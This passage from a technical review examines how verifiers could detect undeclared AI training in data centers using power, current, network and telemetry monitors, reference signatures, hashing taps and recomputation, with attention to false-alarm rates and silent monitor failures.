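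The example is only illustrative because it assumes that the testbed's error rates carry over and that the verifier judges each window on its own, which no sensible verifier would do. The error rates could be lower, since the classifier made no errors on new runs of ordinary work that was already in its training data. Much of the 3.06 percent may come from fitting it to recognize disguised training as well. On work missing from its training data, the rate could be much higher.

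### Requiring repeated flags

A simple remedy is to raise an alarm only after several flags in a row. If errors in successive windows were independent, the probability of three false flags in a row would be 0.0306^3, or about 1 in 35,000. In the example, requiring three flags would leave about 2,700 false alarms a day instead of 8.7 million, and the verifier would still catch 97 percent of the 90-second periods with training. Requiring five would leave one or two false alarms a day.

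However, the false flags are probably not independent. A total of 8.8 million could mean that the classifier wrongly flags each GPU 88 times a day at random moments, or that it wrongly flags 3,060 GPUs all day and never the others. Requiring repeated flags would remove almost all of the errors in the first case but none in the second.

Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest something closer to the second case. Lengthening the windows from 5 to 120 seconds raised the classifier's accuracy by less than one percentage point. If the errors came from random moments, having 24 times as much data in each window should have removed nearly all of them. So the errors seem to be concentrated in particular workloads. The published rates imply about 380 false flags in the whole test. An average run contributed 19 windows, so 20 runs misclassified from beginning to end would account for all of them. Rahman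 and Tajdari don't report how the errors were distributed across runs.

### Pooling GPUs, and the errors they share

A large training run occupies many GPUs at once, so a verifier can also count how many the classifier flags at the same time. Among 10,000 GPUs on permitted work, the classifier would wrongly flag about 306 at any moment. If the errors were independent, this count would typically vary by only 17, so a training run on 1,000 of the GPUs would stand out immediately.

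Pooling loses most of its value if the GPUs tend to produce errors together. If ρ is the correlation between the errors on any two of them, n GPUs provide only as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.01, 10,000 GPUs are worth 99, and the typical variation grows from 17 to about 170. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth 10, and the variation is about 540.

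Data centers have many shared causes of error, because an operator may run the same model and software on thousands of GPUs and update them together. Suppose a new release of the serving software groups requests differently, and the classifier mistakes the result for training. It then flags every GPU running that release, window after window. Requiring repeated flags doesn't help, and pooling makes the verifier more confident in the wrong answer. The classifier may also miss a training job on all its GPUs if the job happens to look like inference.

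One advantage of shared errors is that a single explanation can clear thousands of GPUs. If the number of flags jumps on the day of a software release, the verifier can check the release first. But it can't dismiss every such jump, because a new training run also starts on many GPUs at once.

Correlated errors also make it hard to establish a low error rate in advance. Suppose a verifier can investigate ten false alarms a day at a site with 100,000 GPUs. The detector can then raise at most one false alarm per 10,000 GPU-days. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 30,000 GPU-days of testing without a single false alarm. That is 720,000 GPU-hours, as much as 1,000 chips provide in a month and over 6,000 times the length of Rahman and Tajdari's recordings. This calculation assumes independent errors, so testing 1,000 chips that all run the same service would provide much less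 evidence.

### Accumulating evidence over a day

Kimpson and colleagues, who look for training in a facility's power draw, combine recordings in a way that lets the verifier stop at any time. They compare the score V of each five-minute recording with the scores of 5,000 simulated recordings of permitted work:

p = (1 + number of permitted scores at or above V) / 5,001

A low p means permitted work rarely scores this high. The test converts p into a factor, 1 / (2√p), and multiplies the factors of successive recordings. It raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000.

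The product behaves like the fortune of a gambler betting against the operator's claim. If the work is permitted and the recordings are independent, the factor averages about 1, as in a fair game. In a fair game, the chance that a gambler's fortune ever grows a thousandfold is at most one in a thousand, however long the game lasts. A single recording can multiply the product by at most 35, so one strange recording isn't enough for an alarm. When the product is 1, as it is at the start of a test, five recordings in a row from the top 1 percent of permitted scores are enough, which takes 25 minutes. A score in the middle of the permitted range multiplies the product by 0.71, which counts as evidence for the operator.

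Without such a test, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per recording would produce at least one false flag on 94 percent of permitted days, if the day's 288 five-minute recordings were independent. The accumulating test raised 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated permitted days, or 0.15 percent. The intended rate was 0.1 percent, and the difference could easily be chance. Kimpson and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that counts flagged recordings and raises an alarm when there are too many for a permitted day (about ten, if recordings are independent). It raised 2 false alarms in the 2,000 days, but it requires the verifier to choose the observation time in advance.

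The product also shrinks during permitted work, typically to around 10^−24 after a day. If training began at that point, an alarm would take at least 18 recordings, or an hour and a half. After a month of permitted work, an alarm would take at least a day and a half. A verifier would therefore want to restart the test regularly, but each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm. With daily restarts and a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm per restart, one meter would raise a false alarm about every 2.7 years. Sixty meters, one for each main switchboard at Meta's site, would together raise one about every 17 days.

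That seems manageable, but it depends on permitted work scoring as it did in the simulation, because a small persistent bias would accumulate until it caused a false alarm. If a real service always scored just inside the top tenth of the simulated permitted scores, no single recording would look suspicious, but each would multiply the product by 1.58, and the alarm would sound after 80 minutes.

The 2,000 permitted days came from the same simulation as the 5,000 recordings that the test used for comparison, so they confirm that the method of combining recordings works but can't reveal a bias of this kind. Kimpson and colleagues warn that false alarms in a real facility could be more correlated, for example because of a background load that persists for weeks.

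### What a 15-second monitor averages away

Errors also depend on how often a monitor takes readings and what it does with them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's network monitor stored a reading every 15 seconds, but the traffic came in far shorter bursts. A 1.4-megabyte image crosses their 12.5 GB/s link at full speed in about a tenth of a millisecond, and the link also runs at full speed when GPUs exchange gradients.

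Training and text inference differ mainly in how much of the time such bursts fill. At an average of 2 GB/s, training keeps the link busy 16 percent of the time, or almost four hours a day. Text inference at 10 kB/s keeps it busy for less than a tenth of a second a day. The momentary rate is a poor measure of this difference because it depends on whether the monitor samples during a burst.

Measurements of total volume are more reliable. The network card counts every byte, so the difference between two readings of its counter gives the exact total for the interval, however short the bursts were. The monitor misses only the timing within the interval, such as whether the bytes arrived in one burst or a thousand.

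Totals over longer periods also smooth out chance variation in demand. At 0.5 requests per second, the image service would produce an average of 7.5 images every 15 seconds. If requests arrived at random, about 14 percent of 15-second intervals would contain 11 or more images, enough to push the interval's average above the alert level of 1 MB/s. This would cause more than 30 false alerts an hour. For a five-minute average to exceed the same level, the service would have to produce at least 215 images instead of the expected 150, which would practically never happen by chance.

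Sarbakysh and Moskvin similarly call alerts on momentary rates noisy and consider their hourly volume alert much more reliable. However, as calculated earlier, the image service would probably set off the volume alert too if it ran for a full hour. Totaling over a longer period removes random errors but not errors caused by a badly placed threshold.

### Intrusion detection and website identification

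Other fields, such as intrusion detection (monitoring a computer network for attacks), have already moved traffic classifiers from the laboratory to live networks. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why systems that learn what normal traffic looks like had been studied so much but used so little in practice. Drawing on experience rather than a new experiment, they argued that false alarms took up too much of analysts' time, real traffic varied enormously, and researchers lacked good data for testing. They also argued that machine learning is better at recognizing familiar activity than at finding something new. This favors a verifier, who already knows a good deal about what training looks like.

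Researchers have measured how accurately websites can be identified from encrypted traffic. The Tor network hides which websites its users visit by encrypting their traffic and passing it through three relays. An observer near the user can still see the length, direction and timing of the data packets. To identify a page, the observer records many visits to known pages and then trains a classifier on those recordings. By 2014, researchers had reported success rates above 90 percent on sets of 100 pages.

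In *A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks*, Juarez, Afroz and colleagues (2014) tested what happens when the observer's conditions differ from the user's. They automatically loaded the home pages of 100 popular sites, fitted a classifier to 36 recordings of each, and then changed one condition at a time.

| What changed between fitting and testing | Accuracy without the change | Accuracy with it |
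|---|---|---|
| Minor update of the Tor browser (3.5 to 3.5.2.1) | 76 percent | 72 percent |
| Major difference in version (3.5 to 2.4.7) | 76 percent | 16 percent |
| Singapore to New York | 76 percent | 69 percent |
| Leuven to New York | 67 percent | 9 percent |
| A second page loading at the same time | 77 percent | 10 percent |

The age of the recordings mattered too. Accuracy fell below 50 percent in less than ten days, because the pages themselves changed.

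The machines in Singapore and New York were in the same company's data centers, while the one in Leuven was on a university network. Juarez and colleagues suspect that the two data centers had similar internet connections. A classifier can evidently still work after a large change of location if the technical conditions stay similar. A small software update also harms it much less than a large one, which suggests that the size of a software change matters more to a verifier than the number of changes.

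They also measured the effect of the base rate. Their observer looked for visits to four pages among roughly 35,000. The classifier caught 80 percent of these visits and had a false-alarm rate of about 2.6 percent, close to that of the telemetry classifier. If users visited 30,000 pages equally often, only 0.4 percent of flags would be correct. In a record of real browsing by 80 paid participants, the four home pages made up 3.5 percent of visits, which raises the share of correct flags to 53 percent. For four less popular pages with 0.5 percent of visits, the formula gives about 13 percent. (The paper prints 0.13 percent, probably because of a slip in converting to percentages.)

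Part of the problem was that the classifier always had to name one of the pages it knew. Juarez and colleagues tested it on 100 addresses from each of three participants' browsing records, and only 97 of its 1,200 answers were correct. When they let it answer "unknown" if its confidence was low, false alarms in the experiment with 35,000 pages fell from 647 to 235, and it still detected as many target visits. The telemetry classifier also outputs a probability, so a verifier could give it the same option. But some of the wrong answers were confident, and this remedy doesn't catch those.

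All these recordings came from automated visits. Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso were the first to check the classifier's answers with genuine Tor traffic, in *Online Website Fingerprinting* (2022). They fitted their classifier to traffic from an exit relay, where the destination is visible. Accuracy could exceed 95 percent for five popular websites, but it did not exceed 80 percent for 25 websites or 60 percent for 100, according to the paper's figures as quoted by The Hacker News (2021). They concluded that the method is probably infeasible in practice for more than a small set of sites.

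Identification therefore remained possible with real data, but only for narrow questions. The field also took ten years after Juarez and colleagues' critique to get its first dataset of genuine Tor recordings, which Jansen, Wails and Johnson published in *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting* (2024). They write that earlier work had relied almost entirely on synthetic data, despite evidence that such data misrepresent the real world.

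### Where the comparison fails

A declared and inspected data center should be easier to monitor than Tor in several ways. The operator can tell the verifier which hardware, model and software it uses, and the verifier can check at least some of this, while the observer of a Tor user has to guess the browser version, the connection and what else the user is doing. The verifier can also demand an explanation or an inspection if a recording looks suspicious, but someone watching Tor traffic usually can't ask the user about it.

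The task is also simpler, because the verifier mainly has to determine whether a GPU is training, not tell thousands of web pages apart. A large training run lasts for weeks, while a page loads in seconds, so the verifier has many chances to detect the run. The accuracy figures for Tor therefore can't be used to predict accuracy in data centers. The arithmetic of rare events still applies, as does the finding that a change of software or network can ruin a classifier that worked well in the laboratory.

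In other respects, a data center is harder to monitor than Tor. A false accusation could damage an agreement between states, while a wrong flag does little harm to a Tor observer. A single data center operator can also change the work on 100,000 GPUs overnight, whereas Tor users choose their pages largely independently.

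## Calibrating on the operator's own machines

A verifier can record permitted work on the operator's machines and later flag whatever departs from those recordings, instead of bringing a classifier from the laboratory. The chips, software and sensor then stay the same between calibration and monitoring. Kimpson, who found no earlier test of this idea with sensors outside the chip, tried it on one GPU in November 2026. The method worked well when the reference recordings covered all permitted work. When they left some out, the monitor sometimes raised constant false alarms and sometimes, without any warning, stopped detecting training.

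### What the inspector does

Scher and Thiergart proposed the method in 2024. The operator runs its most common permitted workloads while an inspector reads the code to confirm what is running, and records power, network traffic or other signals. After that, the verifier only compares new readings with those recordings. The inspector needs to see the code again only if the readings stop matching or the operator introduces a workload with a new signature.

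The inspector doesn't need to see the most sensitive data, because the operator can use harmless requests for the recording. A model that answers questions about sports should load the chips in much the same way as one that answers questions about cybersecurity. But the code is still secret, so Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site for a time with limited contact with their home country. They also leave open how narrowly to define a workload. For example, serving Llama 3 70B on 128 GPUs may or may not have the same signature as serving it on 16.

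Kimpson reports that Baker and colleagues propose a variant in which the verifier records permitted work on its own hardware. This spares the operator the inspection, but the signatures then have to transfer to other machines. Even with an inspection, the inspector can't record on each of 100,000 GPUs, so most would have to match a reference from other GPUs of the same type. Kimpson recorded the signatures on the same card he monitored, so his results don't show whether they transfer.

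### One GPU, 23.4 hours

Kimpson clamped a current probe around a supply cable of an H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of work. All AI work used one language model with 168 million parameters. The permitted work was decode, prefill and idle time, which he calls declared work because under an agreement the operator would have to declare it in advance.

He cut the recordings into five-second windows and described each with 25 features that don't depend on the signal's strength, adapted from the earlier current classifier by Gargiulo and Kulp. An isolation forest then gives each window a score. Each of its 500 trees splits a sample of declared windows at random values of random features until most of them are separate. An unusual window ends up alone after few splits, so it gets a high score:

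score = 2^(−h / c)

Here h is the average number of splits it takes to isolate the window, and c is about 10.2 with the software's default settings. The trees include no windows from training. Kimpson set the alarm threshold at 0.629, the score that 95 percent of windows fell below in separate recordings of decode and idle, about 14 minutes each. That score corresponds to an average of slightly under seven splits.

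On the test day, the check wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of decode windows and 0.1 percent of idle windows. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor, which scores a new window every second and raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold. The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. It also detected all 188 short episodes of training he had inserted between stretches of inference, typically within three seconds. The result hardly changed when he varied the threshold rule or the number of flags needed for an alarm.

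The 8.8 hours are weaker evidence than they seem, because the GPU was idle for 8.35 of them. Decode accounts for less than half an hour, and the test day included no prefill. The monitor raised no alarms during decode, but the true rate there could still be as high as 6.3 an hour, at 95 percent confidence. Even one alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours would be far too many for a large site, since 100,000 GPUs would produce about 270,000 alarms a day.

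Across the five decode runs, the check wrongly flagged five of 850 windows. Each was the first window of its run, so the check never flagged steady decode. A production server starts rarely, but it may serve several models under changing demand, and Kimpson points out that the operator of such a server would have far more work to record.

These error rates also shouldn't be applied to production because the model was small. In each decode step, the GPU has to read all the weights from memory. At two bytes per weight and the H200's 4.8 terabytes per second, this takes at least 0.07 milliseconds for Kimpson's model and about 3 milliseconds for one with 8 billion parameters. The current can therefore fluctuate at quite different frequencies for the two models. A verifier would have to measure the error rates again for the larger model, as well as make new recordings.

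### How long a recording stays valid

Decode looked much the same on the four days when Kimpson recorded it, but idle time varied more. The threshold of 0.629 flags 9 percent of idle windows from the calibration day but only 0.1 percent from the day before.

This difference probably made the decode result look better than it usually would. A threshold set above 95 percent of declared windows should flag about 5 percent of similar work. But nearly all the calibration windows above the threshold were idle, and they raised the threshold well above most decode scores. With a quieter idle recording, the threshold would have been lower and the check would probably have flagged more decode. When Kimpson resampled the two calibration runs, the threshold varied between 0.545 and 0.641.

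The instrument may have contributed to the variation in the idle recordings. The device that digitized the current had no filter to keep fast changes from appearing as false low frequencies. These false frequencies add at most 0.32 percent to the signal's variance during training, but when the GPU is idle and the current is small, they could outweigh the real signal by up to 13 to 1. A verifier who replaced the digitizer might therefore have to repeat the idle recordings, even if nothing else in the data center had changed.

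A short reference did much worse. Using ten windows spread over about four minutes of one decode run as the reference, Kimpson flagged 11 percent of the rest of that run and 29 percent of decode from other days. He used a different rule for flagging here, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the 0.6 percent, but they are a good reason to record on several days. The study covers too little time to show whether a reference would stay valid for months.

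### Loud and silent failures

Kimpson then removed parts of the reference, which consists of the recordings that the trees learn from (the fit) and the recordings that set the threshold. The result depends on which of the two sets lacks a workload.

| In the fit | Used for the threshold | Result on declared work | Result on training episodes | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| decode, prefill, idle | decode, idle | one alarm in 8.8 hours | detected all 188 | none |
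| decode, idle | decode, idle | flagged all prefill windows | not tested | loud |
| decode | decode | in alarm for 99.97 percent of idle time | 164 of 188 began during an alarm | loud |
| decode | decode, idle | no alarms | missed all 188 | silent |

A loud failure produces alarms on permitted work, so the verifier notices that something is wrong. When the reference did not include idle, the monitor raised only four alarms during 8.35 hours of idle time, but they lasted almost the entire period. The verifier should therefore also record the time spent in alarm, because the number of alarms alone would make a useless monitor look almost acceptable.

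In the silent failure, half of the threshold recordings were idle, a workload missing from the data used to fit the trees. These idle windows scored high, and the 95 percent rule set the threshold among them, at 0.786. Nearly all training scored below that, so the monitor didn't flag it. Prefill was also missing from the fit, but the raised threshold hid this too, because the monitor flagged no prefill. Any workload left out of the fit can cause the same failure if it scores higher than training and makes up more than 5 percent of the threshold recordings.

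Both failures can happen without any dishonesty if someone forgets a workload. An operator could also corrupt the recordings on purpose, which is why Kimpson wants the verifier to witness them. He compares this to template-based inspections of nuclear warheads, where inspectors must first establish that a reference item is genuine before checking each warhead against it.

### Known training as a check

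A monitor that raises no alarms may be working well, or it may be unable to detect training. The verifier can find out with a positive control, which means running a known training program to see whether the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged every window of ordinary training, while the silently failing one flagged 0.17 percent, so a single control run would have revealed the failure.

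Smaller errors are harder to catch this way. If the threshold is only somewhat too high, the monitor can still flag ordinary training but miss training that looks more like the declared work. The scores for declared work and training are close. With the complete reference, declared windows scored from 0.39 to 0.68, and training scored from 0.66 to 0.71. The lowest score in the training run closest to serving was 0.658, less than one split away from the threshold. Kimpson therefore recommends controls that resemble the declared work as closely as the training the verifier wants to detect does. An example would be a small training job on a GPU that is also serving requests.

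An alarm is also less informative than one from a classifier. While the GPU did undeclared non-AI work, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time, because that work was not in the reference. This is correct if the agreement requires the operator to declare everything. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but doesn't establish a violation. The method suits a data center that serves a few models for months. In a research cluster where people try something new every day, the inspector would have to be present almost constantly.

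### A classifier from other recordings

Kimpson also tested transfer directly. He used Gargiulo and Kulp's method to fit two classifiers to their published recordings, then applied both to his own recordings. The first classifier was fitted to ordinary work only, and the second to ordinary work and disguised training. He also made 300 new recordings to their design, using his own GPU and probe, and fitted a replica of their classifier to these.

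| Detector | Fitted to | Decode wrongly flagged | Prefill wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp, ordinary work | their recordings | 0% | 2.4% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, disguised training added | their recordings | 0% | 100% |
| Replica | 300 separate recordings on Kimpson's GPU | 0% | 100% |
| Kimpson's classifier | training and declared work on the monitored GPU | 1.5% | 4% |
| Signature check | declared work on the monitored GPU | 0.6% | 0.6% |

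The prefill figures in the last two rows are optimistic, because those detectors had already learned from the same recording.

Both of Gargiulo and Kulp's versions recognized all of Kimpson's ordinary training and never mistook decode for training. The decode result is reassuring because Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings contained no decode. For prefill, the false-alarm rate was either 2.4 or 100 percent, and a verifier couldn't have known in advance which to expect. Differences in data processing may explain part of this, since Kimpson's version of the method was about 91 percent accurate on Gargiulo and Kulp's own recordings, compared with the 97 percent they reported.

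The replica is the more informative case because it used the same chip and probe. It scored 0.93 in its own cross-validation, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but still flagged all declared prefill as training, and the hardware can't be the reason. Its recordings came from differently designed workloads, which agrees with the telemetry evidence that a new workload is harder for a classifier than a new chip.

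Kimpson's own classifier avoids most of this problem because it was fitted to data from the monitored GPU. But it gave 98.8 percent of the calibration windows a score of exactly zero, so its threshold was also zero. With that threshold, a window classified as AI work counts as training if even one of the 500 trees votes for training. The classifier raised three alarms in the half hour of decode, and small changes in serving could easily add more.

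### After an update of the serving software

No study has followed a reference through a software update, so this paragraph extrapolates from Kimpson's results. Suppose an operator introduces prefix caching, which shortens prefill and so changes the GPU's current. If the new windows don't resemble anything in the reference, the monitor raises an alarm on every server with the new release, probably within minutes of the update. Inspectors would lose time to these false alarms, but the alarms would not hide training.

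Stopping the alarms after an update carries more risk than the update itself. The quickest way is to raise the threshold by adding recordings of the new release to the threshold set while leaving the fit unchanged, but that combination blinded Kimpson's monitor. The verifier should instead add the new release to the fit, set the threshold on separate recordings, and then repeat the positive controls. It should also remove the old release from the reference once no server uses it, since each workload there widens the range of signals that pass.

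An operator could prevent most of the alarms by installing the release on a few servers first and letting the inspector record them over several days before updating the rest. An urgent security fix might not allow such a delay, so the agreement would need a rule for the period without a valid reference.

Some updates, such as those that only change how often the GPU is idle, may not trigger an alarm. But even these could trigger one, because a monitor trained on short prefills and pauses separately may classify a five-second window containing both as new.

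The recording takes little machine time. Fifty combinations of model and software, each with four recordings of 14 minutes, would occupy one GPU for about 47 hours. Arranging access to the code for all fifty, and again after each major change, would be much harder.

### Negotiating a traffic limit

Sarbakysh and Moskvin's protocol also lets the operator's own workload influence the calibration. The verifier proposes a default limit of 1 to 10 megabits per second between nodes, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect most operators to accept. An operator who shows that its inference needs unusually high traffic can negotiate a higher limit with the verifier.

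This is simpler than a reference recording because the result is a single number that anyone can check. But the limit works like an unfitted version of Kimpson's threshold. If the default ignores a legitimate use, such as moving the KV cache between machines, the operator exceeds it at once and the mistake is obvious. If the two sides then raise the limit to allow that use, it can miss training without anyone noticing. For example, a limit of 5.2 GB/s, the upper estimate for one of DeepSeek's prefill nodes, would let through the testbed's training runs at 2 to 3 GB/s.

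A positive control would also help. After each change to the limit, the verifier could run a known training job across the boundary and check that it still triggers an alert or slows down enough. The protocol doesn't include this step or specify how the verifier would confirm that the traffic in the operator's demonstration comes from inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that finding an accurate limit by experiment would mean running all variations of the workloads for a long time, and they would prefer to calculate it.

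### Replaying recorded work

A reference covers only what runs during the inspector's visit, when traffic may be light. Replaying recorded traffic can fill some of the gaps. Several companies have published records of real requests, such as the sample from Kimi, and a program can send artificial prompts of the recorded lengths to a test server at the recorded times.

Replaying recorded requests preserves the bursts, the pauses and the mix of long and short prompts that ordinary benchmarks lack. If the record also marks which requests share text, as Kimi's does, the replay can reproduce the reuse of cached prefixes. The replay doesn't preserve the text itself, so the test server would end its answers at different points unless the program forces the recorded lengths. In a mixture-of-experts model, the text also determines which experts process the tokens, so artificial prompts may distribute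 the work differently over the GPUs.

Another difficulty is that a testbed may be too small to replay all the traffic. If it can handle only a hundredth, it would be better to keep whole groups of related requests and drop other groups than to replay every hundredth request. Replaying every hundredth request would lose most of the cache reuse, because an earlier request with the same prefix would have only about a one in a hundred chance of being in the sample. Timing also matters, since people wait for an answer before they write the next message. If requests are replayed at fixed times on a slow test server, a follow-up can arrive before the answer it refers to.

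Operators can capture network traffic by recording the exchanges between machines instead of the users' requests. Chakra, an open format from the industry group MLCommons, represents a run as a graph of computing, memory and communication operations, with links showing which operations must wait for others. A replay program can send messages of the same sizes between the same machines in the same order, without the original model or data. A verifier could use a recorded training run as a positive control for a traffic limit.

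Such a replay is of little use for a current probe or power meter if it sends the messages but replaces the computation with waiting, because the chips then draw little power. It is also tied to the original layout, so a recording from 1,024 GPUs can't simply run on eight. In a simulator, the result depends on how well the simulator represents the network. The recording may also reveal secrets. For instance, a message of about 14 kilobytes per token suggests a model with a width of 7,168 at two bytes per number.

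The most useful place for a replay may be the operator's own hardware. The operator could briefly take a production server out of service, and an inspector could watch a busy hour replayed on it with artificial text in place of customers' messages. The inspector would record the run as part of the reference. The replay would use the operator's real software and cabling, which no outside testbed can offer. But the neighboring machines wouldn't take part, so a replay on one server would miss the traffic and waiting that occur when a model is spread over many servers.

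### Trials in working data centers

By December 2026, at least one trial with live work was under way. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a cluster at a government-funded research institute, where the operator has agreed to have verification equipment in the production path. The institute decides how to attack the equipment, and Lucid Computing doesn't see the test plan in advance. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* adds that the equipment is on racks of H100 servers and that the testers will also publish negative findings. Amodo is building its own pilot on a rack of H200s to recompute declared work.

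These accounts come from the companies that develop the technology, and no error rates from either project appear to be public yet. In its *ai infra field guide*, Lucid Computing offers researchers a third, more limited site, a cage with one cabinet in a production facility in Sunnyvale, California, where they can test power and network sensors under realistic conditions. The company says the site isn't a full AI training cluster and doesn't guarantee GPUs. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy.

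A research institute's cluster is a good place to look for false alarms, because many people run different jobs there. It is less suitable for testing what happens when an operator serves one model from thousands of GPUs and updates them all in the same night. That would require a trial at a commercial service.

To test whether testbed results hold in production, a trial would have to record several signals on one clock, including the bytes each machine sends to each other machine, the chips' telemetry once a second, and the supply current of at least some GPUs. It should also include a power meter that takes about four readings per second and doesn't average them over long periods. Readings from such a meter during real serving would be especially valuable, since Kimpson and colleagues had to set their threshold on simulated serving.

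The trial would also need a log of what ran where, including the model, software release, number of machines and cache settings, as well as the times of updates, restarts and hardware faults. The verifier should fix its thresholds before the test period and insert known training runs at times unknown to the people reading the alarms. The results should include false alarms and time in alarm for each workload and release, not only an overall average.

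A small trial can find serious problems but can't establish a very low error rate. Four servers with eight GPUs each provide 2,880 GPU-days in 90 days, about a tenth of the 30,000 needed to show that a site with 100,000 GPUs would have at most ten false alarms a day. A longer trial would come closer and would also include more software updates, which may matter more than the extra GPU-days.

All of these results depend on the log being correct. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators attach a declaration to each workload they load, stating whether it is training or inference and where in memory the weights and data are. But matching a declared signature doesn't prove that the declared work took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) assumes that it did, because a power meter alone can't confirm this. The verifier would have to check the work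 itself, for example by rerunning part of it.

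## Checking the work by recomputing it

A verifier can rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results without knowing what training or serving usually looks like. Heavy KV cache traffic or a regular power cycle can't cause a false alarm, because the check doesn't measure either. But the same model can produce slightly different numbers on different machines, so the comparison needs a tolerance. A tolerance set on a testbed may not suit a data center.

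### From the network link to the rerun

nacicankaya's note of April 2026 describes how network taps could supply the evidence. Two months later, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, worked out a design for the links between a data center and the outside world.

The tap computes a hash of the traffic, a 32-byte fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the data changes. The verifier receives only the hashes and their times, while the operator keeps the prompts and answers. The operator can also tap the verifier's link to confirm that it carries nothing but hashes. Later, the verifier can pick any hash and demand the data that produced it. The operator sends that data to a secure facility that doesn't show it to the verifier directly.

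The facility hashes the data again, and an exact match proves that the same data crossed the link. It then runs the declared model on the prompt and compares the result with the recorded answer. The hashes can match exactly because the operator stored the data, but the answers may have to be compared approximately.

The operator needs an index of which prompts each hash covers. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 network packets with one token each, and two prompts produce answers of 120 and 70 tokens. If the answers go out one after the other, the first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second, so the operator has to supply both prompts to recompute it. The operator also has to store the identifiers and creation times sent with each token, because a rerun could not reproduce them. Operators rarely keep the packets' address headers, so nacicankaya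 suggests hashing only the contents.

For 100,000 GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens per second, Cankaya and colleagues estimate 1,260 petabytes of stored answers and 200 petabytes of hashes a year. Disks for the answers would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center. They call this an upper bound because it assumes about 200 bytes of data and a separate hash for every token. Using one hash per 100 packets would reduce the hashes to 2 petabytes and stop the verifier from recovering short answers by hashing every likely sequence of tokens and looking for a match.

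The verifier reruns only a random sample. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them, then

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96 percent chance of catching an operator who misreports 0.1 percent of its records, however large the data center is. This assumes that honest records always pass. If 1 percent of them failed because of numerical differences, the same checks would produce about 32 false alarms and three correct ones.

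A match confirms that the declared work took place, but the same chips could also have done other work. Cankaya and colleagues argue that enough confirmed work would leave the chips no time for anything else. The verifier therefore still needs compute accounting and a good estimate of how long the declared work takes. Taps on the outside links also make it harder to get the results of undeclared work out of the building.

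### What taps cost and where they reach

nacicankaya estimates that taps on all outside links would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data center. For a site with 200,000 GPUs that cost about $9.3 billion to build, the parts come to $885,000, even with 100 times the traffic expected from serving users.

Internal optical taps would add about 0.2 to 1.5 percent to the cost of a cluster, depending on which level of the network they monitor. At the lower end, about $25,000 of equipment monitors the links that leave a $12 million group of 256 GPUs, switching between them at random and capturing about 0.01 percent of their traffic. The note gives inconsistent figures for the storage network: 0.3 to 0.5 percent in the main text and 0.6 to 0.75 percent in the detailed calculation. All these figures cover hardware components but not the physical security needed to stop traffic from bypassing the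 taps.

Internal taps raise a problem that outside links mostly avoid. No operator could store all the gradients and intermediate results that its GPUs exchange, so it would have to recompute whatever the verifier asked about. A recomputed result that differs by one bit fails the hash check, even if it's correct for every practical purpose. nacicankaya suggests that the taps could store the few samples they capture, which would allow an approximate comparison. The operator could instead log enough detail to repeat the computation bit for bit, but nacicankaya considers this more speculative.

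The wiring can also prevent a tap from working. An optical splitter diverts some of the light, which may cause a link with an already weak signal to fail. nacicankaya cites measurements from Meta's data centers in which received power varies widely between links, and expects that even a 10 percent split would measurably increase failures. A trial on a few good links could easily miss this. Copper cables can't be split this way, so passive taps would capture none of the traffic inside a GB200 rack, where 72 GPUs can do a substantial amount of training.

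Neither proposal includes a working device. Cankaya and colleagues' Python simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while their 100,000-GPU example needs about 320,000. They point out that existing network equipment already performs the individual steps at high speed, and Amodo Design's test supports this for hashing. No one has reported running the whole chain, from the tap to the rerun, on a production service.

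### Why the same work gives different numbers

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Many language models use a 16-bit format called bf16, which can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. If the chip rounds every sum to this format, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258.

The order depends on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs that share the model, and the kernels, which are the small programs that carry out each operation. It also depends on the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together, which changes from moment to moment with demand. In a mixture-of-experts model, the other requests in the batch can also affect which experts process a token.

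*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, even though the model was set to always choose the most likely token. Once two answers differ in one token, the model generates every later token from different text, so the rest of the answers can differ as well. A verifier who checked an answer only by generating it again would therefore often reject honest work.

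The usual solution is to give the model the prompt and the operator's recorded answer together. The model processes all the tokens in a single prefill, and the verifier checks at each position whether the recorded token is the one the model should have chosen. Because the model predicts each token from the recorded text before it, one early difference doesn't make the rest of the answer diverge. Prefill also processes three to five times as many tokens per second as decode, according to Karvonen and colleagues.

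Exact reruns may become more practical, because kernels whose results don't depend on the batch can produce identical results every time on fixed hardware. Cankaya and colleagues report that DeepSeek released such kernels with its V4 model in April 2026, supposedly with little loss of speed. With ordinary kernels, the operator would have to log what was in each batch, the kernel versions, how the model was split across GPUs, and the random seeds. The verifier would then need the same type of hardware, or software that imitates it exactly.

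### Experiments with approximate comparison

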